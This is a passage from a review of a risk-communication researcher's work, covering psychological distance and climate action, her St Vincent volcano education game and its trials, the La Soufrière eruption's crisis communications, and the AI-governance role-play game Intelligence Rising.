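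More specific information did little better. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a multicountry experiment from May 2025, researchers told people who believe in climate change how many people in their country agree with them. In nearly every country, believers had underestimated the number. Learning it made them slightly more willing to express their opinion, but no more willing to change how they live. The increase was 0.05 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect.

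Providing knowledge has, however, worked poorly as a way to promote sustainable behaviour, and no kind of intervention works very well. *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action* (2025) cites a synthesis of ten meta-analyses, covering 430 studies, in which interventions of all kinds raised sustainable behaviour by only 2 to 7% compared with control groups.

Some evidence also supports Mani. The intervention in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* raised advocacy, activism and civic participation, though from a very low starting point. The paper cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people engage in grassroots advocacy or activism. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), Sinclair and colleagues also identified several effective ways to motivate people who already believe in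 climate change. But their experiment measured intentions, and effort, cost or forgetfulness can stop people from acting on them. The successful interventions, like the moral arguments sent to smartphones, seem to have given people more than facts.

None of this refutes Mani, because she called awareness only the first step. People don't prepare for dangers they have never heard of. Telling them about climate change again achieves little because most already know of it, but few have ever thought about a magnitude 7 eruption.

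These studies also tested members of the public, but Mani was thinking mainly of policymakers. A single official who controls a budget can do more than thousands of worried citizens. After fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, members of the US Congress pressed NASA to search for large asteroids near the Earth, and astronomers have since found most of them. But the British government was badly prepared for COVID-19, even though it had ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest risks for years before 2020. Awareness in government is probably necessary, but officials also need money, a deadline and someone to hold them to it.

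### Does distance explain inaction?

Psychologists call the feeling Mani described "psychological distance". An event can seem remote because it lies in the future, happens somewhere else, affects other kinds of people or may never occur. *Cognition in Climate Change*, a review from October 2025, still treats this as one of the main barriers to climate action.

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, dispute even the premise. They found that in opinion polls most people see climate change as happening now and close by. This leaves room for the "many people" of Mani's argument, but they may well be a minority. The research on whether those people do less about it was mixed. As The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, summarised the review, some studies linked distance to weaker action and others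 found no relationship.

The best test so far comes from Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*. They pooled 40 studies, with 36,305 participants, that measured how distant climate change felt to people and how much they did about it. People who felt it was further away did less, with a correlation of −0.24, and distance accounted for about 6% of the variation in action. They also pooled 34 experiments, with 57,855 participants, in which researchers tried to make climate change feel closer. The average effect on action was 0.03, close to zero.

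One explanation for the gap is that people who care about the climate both read about it, which makes it feel near, and act on it, so nearness and action go together even if neither causes the other. Another is that the experiments were too weak, since reading a short text may not make a problem feel much closer. Langlais and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Experiments that targeted several kinds of distance at once had stronger effects, and under the best conditions the effect on people's intentions exceeded 0.10. They recommend combining such messages with methods that help people carry out their intentions. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025), a study of hikers affected by wildfires, also notes that there is little evidence that reducing distance works on its own.

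The most encouraging field result for Mani comes from Australia. For *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, Nobel and Hiscox (2025) worked with a bank to email 12,985 homeowners in wildfire-prone areas before the 2023 summer. Half received a general message about protecting their property, and half received one that named their suburb. Naming the suburb doubled the share who clicked for more information, from 0.48% (31 people) to 0.96% (62 people). That is about one more click for every 200 emails, and a click doesn't show that someone went on to prepare their home.

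Nobel and Hiscox also point to an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries, in which making climate change feel closer did more than any of the other ten interventions to strengthen the belief that it is a threat. But *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action* notes that some of the interventions in that experiment made people less willing to do something that took effort, such as working to get trees planted.

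Two experiments from October 2026 are closer to Mani's subject because they dealt with risks that most people rarely think about. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system, described in *The As-If Machine* (2026), that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a particular risk has come true for them. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Control groups either read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated. The table gives the increases over each control group, in standard deviations.

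| Topic | Control group | Feeling of closeness | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | Read a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, so a weak method can't explain why only the satellite attack produced a large change in support. Familiarity explains part of the weak result for science funding. Among people who knew little about science funding, support rose by 0.32 and 0.21 standard deviations relative to the two control groups, while among the rest it hardly changed. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes, not behaviour. They also changed their questions between the experiments, so the two sets of figures for support aren't strictly comparable.

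If the pattern holds, Mani's account of distance may suit volcanoes better than climate change, the example she used. An eruption that cut submarine cables in the Luzon Strait would, much like an attack on satellites, break something that people depend on every day and rarely think about, and few people have made up their minds about such an event.

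## Her conference talks and workshops, and the evidence behind them

Most people at CSER's conferences already worry about global catastrophes, so Mani talks to them about how to reach people who don't.

### Talks and workshops, 2022 to 2024

On 20 April, the second day of the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2022, Mani gave a morning talk called "'What works' for global catastrophic risk communication?" and led an afternoon workshop on using scenario exercises to communicate risk. CSER devoted that day of the conference to real catastrophes. CSER (2022) said in the programme that the workshop would introduce participants to these exercises and give them a taste of how to use them.

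The best record of Mani's talk is the short summary in CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022* (2022), since CSER's list of conference videos includes five other speakers from that day but not her. She discussed what communicators can learn from disasters as they unfold, and how to engage the public and stakeholders with information about global catastrophic risks. She also stressed that successful communication needs evaluation.

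Nobody can stage a global catastrophe to see which warnings work. Real disasters are the nearest substitute, because people had to act on what they heard and researchers can ask them about it afterwards. Communicators who skip this evaluation know only that they sent a message. The talk also relied on CSER's argument in the programme that global risks share several difficulties, such as reaching a global audience, so researchers can apply lessons from one risk to others.

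That September, Mani hosted a closed workshop on creative communication with her CSER colleague Paul Ingram and Pablo Suarez, who works on innovation for the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre. They invited humourists, game designers, aerial acrobats and museum curators to work with researchers. Examples for discussion included sculptures representing the share of a country's population lost to war, and the films *Dr. Strangelove* and *Don't Look Up*. The hosts also wanted to combine games with computer models of global threats, so that decision-makers would feel the difficulty of a choice as well as understand it. They eventually hoped to build a network of experts and officials with preparedness plans and communication materials ready for use. In its announcement, CSER described such playful methods as "successfully deployed from rural Zambia to the White House", but gave no measure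 of success.

In 2023, Mani joined Martin Rees, SJ Beard, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and John Burden on a panel about *The Era of Global Risk*, a book of essays by CSER researchers and others. She co-wrote its chapter on natural risks. CSER has a video of the discussion. The University of Cambridge also advertised an alumni event about the book, but she wasn't on that panel.

At the next CCCR, on 17 and 18 September 2024, Mani and Jenty Kirsch-Wood of the UN's disaster risk office chaired the session on risk reduction, response and resilience, according to the programme, CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024). The session's speakers covered New Zealand's ability to withstand a distant nuclear war, Latin America's role in managing global risks, and foods that people could still produce after a nuclear winter. Mani also presented a poster, "Creative approaches to communicating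 global catastrophic risks", on the same subject as the 2022 workshop. CSER has usually held the conference every two years, but it is unclear whether one took place in 2026 or whether Mani took part.

Her lectures elsewhere were more introductory. At the University of New South Wales in Sydney, she was due to introduce the field of existential and global catastrophic risk and explain why CSER draws on several disciplines to study it. One of her two hosts was iCinema, a research centre for immersive film. The announced subject of her talk to the Cambridge University Science and Policy Exchange was how research and policy interact over natural disasters and global catastrophes. In the notice, *Building societal preparedness for globally disruptive volcanic eruptions*, CSER says her research has also used scenario exercises to explore possible futures in biosecurity.

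### The St Vincent game

Mani's most detailed evidence on creative communication comes from *St. Vincent's Volcano*, a video game from her doctorate. She and a team at Plymouth University spent a year building it, mainly for secondary school pupils. *Using video games for volcanic hazard education and communication* (Mani, Cole and Stewart, 2016) describes how it works. Players find their home on a model of the island and lay the official hazard map over the model. They watch reconstructions of the 1902 and 1979 eruptions, with voice-overs in the style of radio broadcasts, and click through scenes about ash fall, pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and rock) and lahars (volcanic mudflows). At the end they take a quiz and win a medal.

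In her thesis, *Using Computer Visualisations to Educate and Communicate Volcanic Hazards to At-Risk Communities* (2018), Mani reports trials on St Vincent between March and May 2015. Some classes played the game, one heard the usual presentation by the University of the West Indies Seismic Research Centre, and others had both. Mani gave everyone a written quiz of 12 open questions before and after, and marked it out of 54 without seeing the names. She collected answers from 126 students aged 14 and 15, but could use only 73 sets, because 31 students hadn't completed both quizzes and 22 had apparently cheated, many by copying from a neighbour or from Wikipedia.

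She also tested 25 adults, 23 of whom gave usable answers. In January 2016 she repeated the combined session with 59 students in Plymouth, to see how it worked for people who don't live near a volcano. The table shows average quiz scores as percentages and gains in percentage points.

| Group | Participants | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, presentation only | 8 | 6.9 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
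| Students, game only | 19 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Students, both in one session | 20 | 7.8 | 18.0 | 10.2 |
| Students, both a week apart | 26 | 16.8 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Adults, game only | 23 | 16.0 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| UK students, both in one session | 59 | 18.2 | 23.0 | 4.9 |

The 65 students on St Vincent who played the game did learn something, gaining an average of 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 9.7). But those who only heard the presentation gained about six marks out of 54, and those who only played the game gained about three. Adding the game to the presentation in a single session made no visible difference.

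Mani also calculated a normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

This comes to about 0.06 for the game-only students, compared with 0.12 for the presentation. Richard Hake, the physicist who devised the measure, classed anything below 0.3 as low, but he was assessing whole physics courses rather than single sessions. Mani's marking scheme also gave extra points for details such as the speed of a pyroclastic flow, so few people could have come near full marks.

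The game's best result came from the students who played it a week after the presentation. They took their first quiz after the presentation, so their 9.1-point gain came on top of whatever it had taught them. The week's gap may have helped, since people tend to remember material better when they see it again after a delay. The students may also have learned some of the material elsewhere, because the trials took place around the island's Volcano Awareness Week.

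None of these comparisons is firm. The presentation-only group was a single class of eight, and Mani couldn't assign classes at random because she had to fit the sessions to the time, laptops and electricity available at each school. The difference between the game and the presentation wasn't statistically significant. The adults had no comparison group, but they gained more from the game alone than the students did, perhaps because they played in groups of seven or fewer and didn't have to stop when a class period ended.

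A year later, Mani tested 37 of the students again and discarded 28 of their results because of cheating. Seven of the remaining nine students scored higher than they had at the start. That is encouraging, but nine students are too few to show that a game produces lasting knowledge.

Mani also filmed the sessions and coded the behaviour of 12 students every 15 seconds. Students who only played the game were actively engaged 58% of the time, for instance asking questions or discussing the task, compared with 8% for those who only heard the presentation. Yet the presentation group learned at least as much by listening quietly, so a livelier workshop doesn't necessarily teach people more.

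The adult sessions led people to share memories of the 1979 eruption, an effect the quiz couldn't measure. In Fancy, a village close to the volcano, the reconstruction of the eruption prompted people to tell one another how they had raised the alarm and escaped. One described the noise and heat of a "thunder cloud" tumbling towards the village. Such stories may teach younger neighbours more than a definition does, though Mani didn't test this.

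The island's newspaper, Searchlight (2015), announced the game and reported that the developers hoped players would learn to recognise the signs of an eruption and know what to do. The students' quiz covered the volcano's history, its hazards and the colours on the map, but not the signs of an eruption or how to respond to them. Mani and her co-authors knew that such knowledge may not lead people to prepare. They cite studies in which communities prepared less after an education programme, in some cases because people came to rely on scientists to warn them in time.

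### The 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière

La Soufrière began erupting again in December 2020 and turned explosive on 9 April 2021. The Seismic Research Centre, cited in Caribbean Today's *UWI's SRC Cops Global Award for Managing La Soufrière Crisis*, says about 16,000 people left before the explosions, with no reported serious injuries or deaths. A post that Mani shared on the fourth anniversary gives the number as over 20,000.

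Mani then studied how the centre had communicated with them. Her co-authors on *Evaluating the crisis communications campaign during the 2020–21 eruption of La Soufrière*, listed in the Geological Society of London's *The 2020-21 Eruption of La Soufrière Volcano, St Vincent*, included the centre's director, Erouscilla Joseph, and Stacey Edwards, who ran its outreach, so the centre was partly assessing itself. The fieldwork was in August 2021, four months after the explosions. Noel (2021) reported for a local radio station that it had three components, including interviews with selected stakeholders. The abstract calls the evaluation large-scale but gives no sample size.

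COVID-19 restrictions had kept the centre from holding its usual meetings, so it relied heavily on social media, television and radio. Mani and her co-authors found that radio was the most important way to reach people across the island, but the communities most exposed to the volcano depended more on word of mouth. The Red Cross and local disaster groups passed information to vulnerable residents and helped coordinate the evacuation. The team concluded that the campaign had probably missed some of those who needed it most, including elderly people, children, and people who read poorly or had little internet access.

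The conclusion is easier to believe because the organisation was frank about its own work. But people's memories of where they got their information can't show whether a particular message made them leave. They could also see and hear the eruption, and the government ordered the evacuation.

They had also had years of preparation. According to *More than a warning*, the centre has been informing Caribbean islands about their volcanoes since 1953, and for the past two decades has run public outreach in quiet years as well as in crises. *An overview of the eruption of La Soufrière Volcano, St Vincent* lists the value of planning before an eruption among the main lessons of the crisis. *The UWI Seismic Research Centre's Response to the 2020–2021 La Soufrière Eruption* (2026), from the international volcanologists' association IAVCEI, treats the eruption as a case study in early warning, with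 communication as one part of a system that also includes knowledge of the risk and preparedness. The low death toll is good evidence that the system as a whole worked, but it can't show how much the communications campaign contributed.

Mani, Barclay and colleagues (2025) published *Lessons from 40 years of communicating volcanic risk during crises* in *Nature Geoscience* in November 2025, 40 years after the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. Mudflows from that volcano buried the town of Armero and killed over 23,000 people. Scientists had mapped the danger weeks earlier, but the authorities didn't get people out in time. Mani and her colleagues argue that risk communication has since become central to managing volcanic crises, and that volcanologists now have effective tools and programmes for it but still face considerable challenges. The people whom the 2021 campaign probably missed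 are a good example. The commentary is four pages long, and its eight specialist authors offer expert judgement rather than new measurements.

### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* applies the scenario exercise to AI, a field with no past disasters of the relevant kind to study. Shahar Avin of CSER devised it after playing in a three-person role-play in 2017 about the future of AI, which "did not end well". CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes the current format, in which four to twelve players act as political leaders, technology executives and their advisers. In each two-year round, the teams choose public and secret actions, including which AI technologies to develop, and a facilitator works out the consequences. A session lasts about four hours and usually covers ten to fourteen years.

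In the early versions, players could attempt almost anything, and the game usually ended when someone developed "radically transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes most of life in practically irreversible ways. The designers later fixed each team's powers and resources and added rules for research and random events, which made sessions more consistent and easier to compare. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022. AI laboratories and several cohorts of doctoral students have played it.

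The designers want players to find radical change through AI more plausible and to learn some lessons from research on AI governance. They also study how players reason under competition. To evaluate this, they survey participants before and after the game, observe play and collect the facilitators' assessments. CSER says publications based on this work will appear soon.

Two papers on the game are already public. Mani is not an author of either, and both describe the game more than its effect on players. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) drew on more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. They called role-play a promising way to explore AI futures and train people to think about them, and described their findings as preliminary. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew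 on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. In these games, races to develop AI tended to destabilise the world, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

This is useful for generating ideas, but it is weak evidence about the real world, because the designers set up rival teams with conflicting aims and so are likely to see rivalry. The facilitators also cannot know whether players later made different decisions at work, which is what Mani set out to study in 2020.

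Her doctoral research shows why a comparison group matters. Without the eight students who heard only the presentation, the St Vincent game would have looked like a clear success. A fair test of *Intelligence Rising* would also compare players with people who spent the same four hours on a good lecture and discussion.

### Do lessons from St Vincent apply to global risks?

When Mani tested her game on St Vincent, the island's volcano had been quiet for 36 years. Mani and colleagues noted that more than half of the islanders were under 35 and had never experienced an eruption there, and that residents gave priority to more frequent hazards such as hurricanes and floods. Governments neglect very large eruptions, a rare global risk, for much the same reason.

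The findings about radio and neighbours could matter even more in a global catastrophe. An eruption or cyberattack that cut submarine cables and power would quickly disrupt social media, while a battery-powered radio needs only a working transmitter within range.

The main difference is that people on St Vincent knew where the danger was and could act on it. A resident of Fancy could see on the map that the village was in the red zone, and could leave when necessary. Hardly anyone can do anything comparable about a magnitude 7 eruption on another continent, let alone about unaligned AI. The islanders also had one scientific centre that had worked there for decades. No organisation has that standing worldwide, and experts disagree about how large the danger from AI is.

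Mani's results from Plymouth also suggest that local relevance helps people learn. Students there gained less than half as much as the St Vincent students who had the same kind of session and gained 10.2 points, even though the quiz included simple facts, such as the volcano's name, that were probably new to many of the Plymouth students. The Plymouth students also started with higher scores and worked under different conditions, so distance from the volcano may not fully explain the difference. But this is the only direct comparison in her research between people who live near a volcano and people who don't.

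Relying on scientists for a warning is also safer on St Vincent than elsewhere. La Soufrière showed warning signs for more than three months before it exploded, and the Seismic Research Centre was monitoring it. Many volcanoes have no such monitoring, and an engineered pandemic might come without warning.

The findings about how to reach people in an emergency therefore probably apply well beyond volcanoes. The findings about learning apply less well, and Mani's measurements on the island don't show whether a scenario exercise would persuade a minister to pay for a monitoring satellite. Her methods transfer more easily. Researchers could compare officials who took part in an exercise with colleagues who only had a briefing, and check a year later how each group had used its budget.
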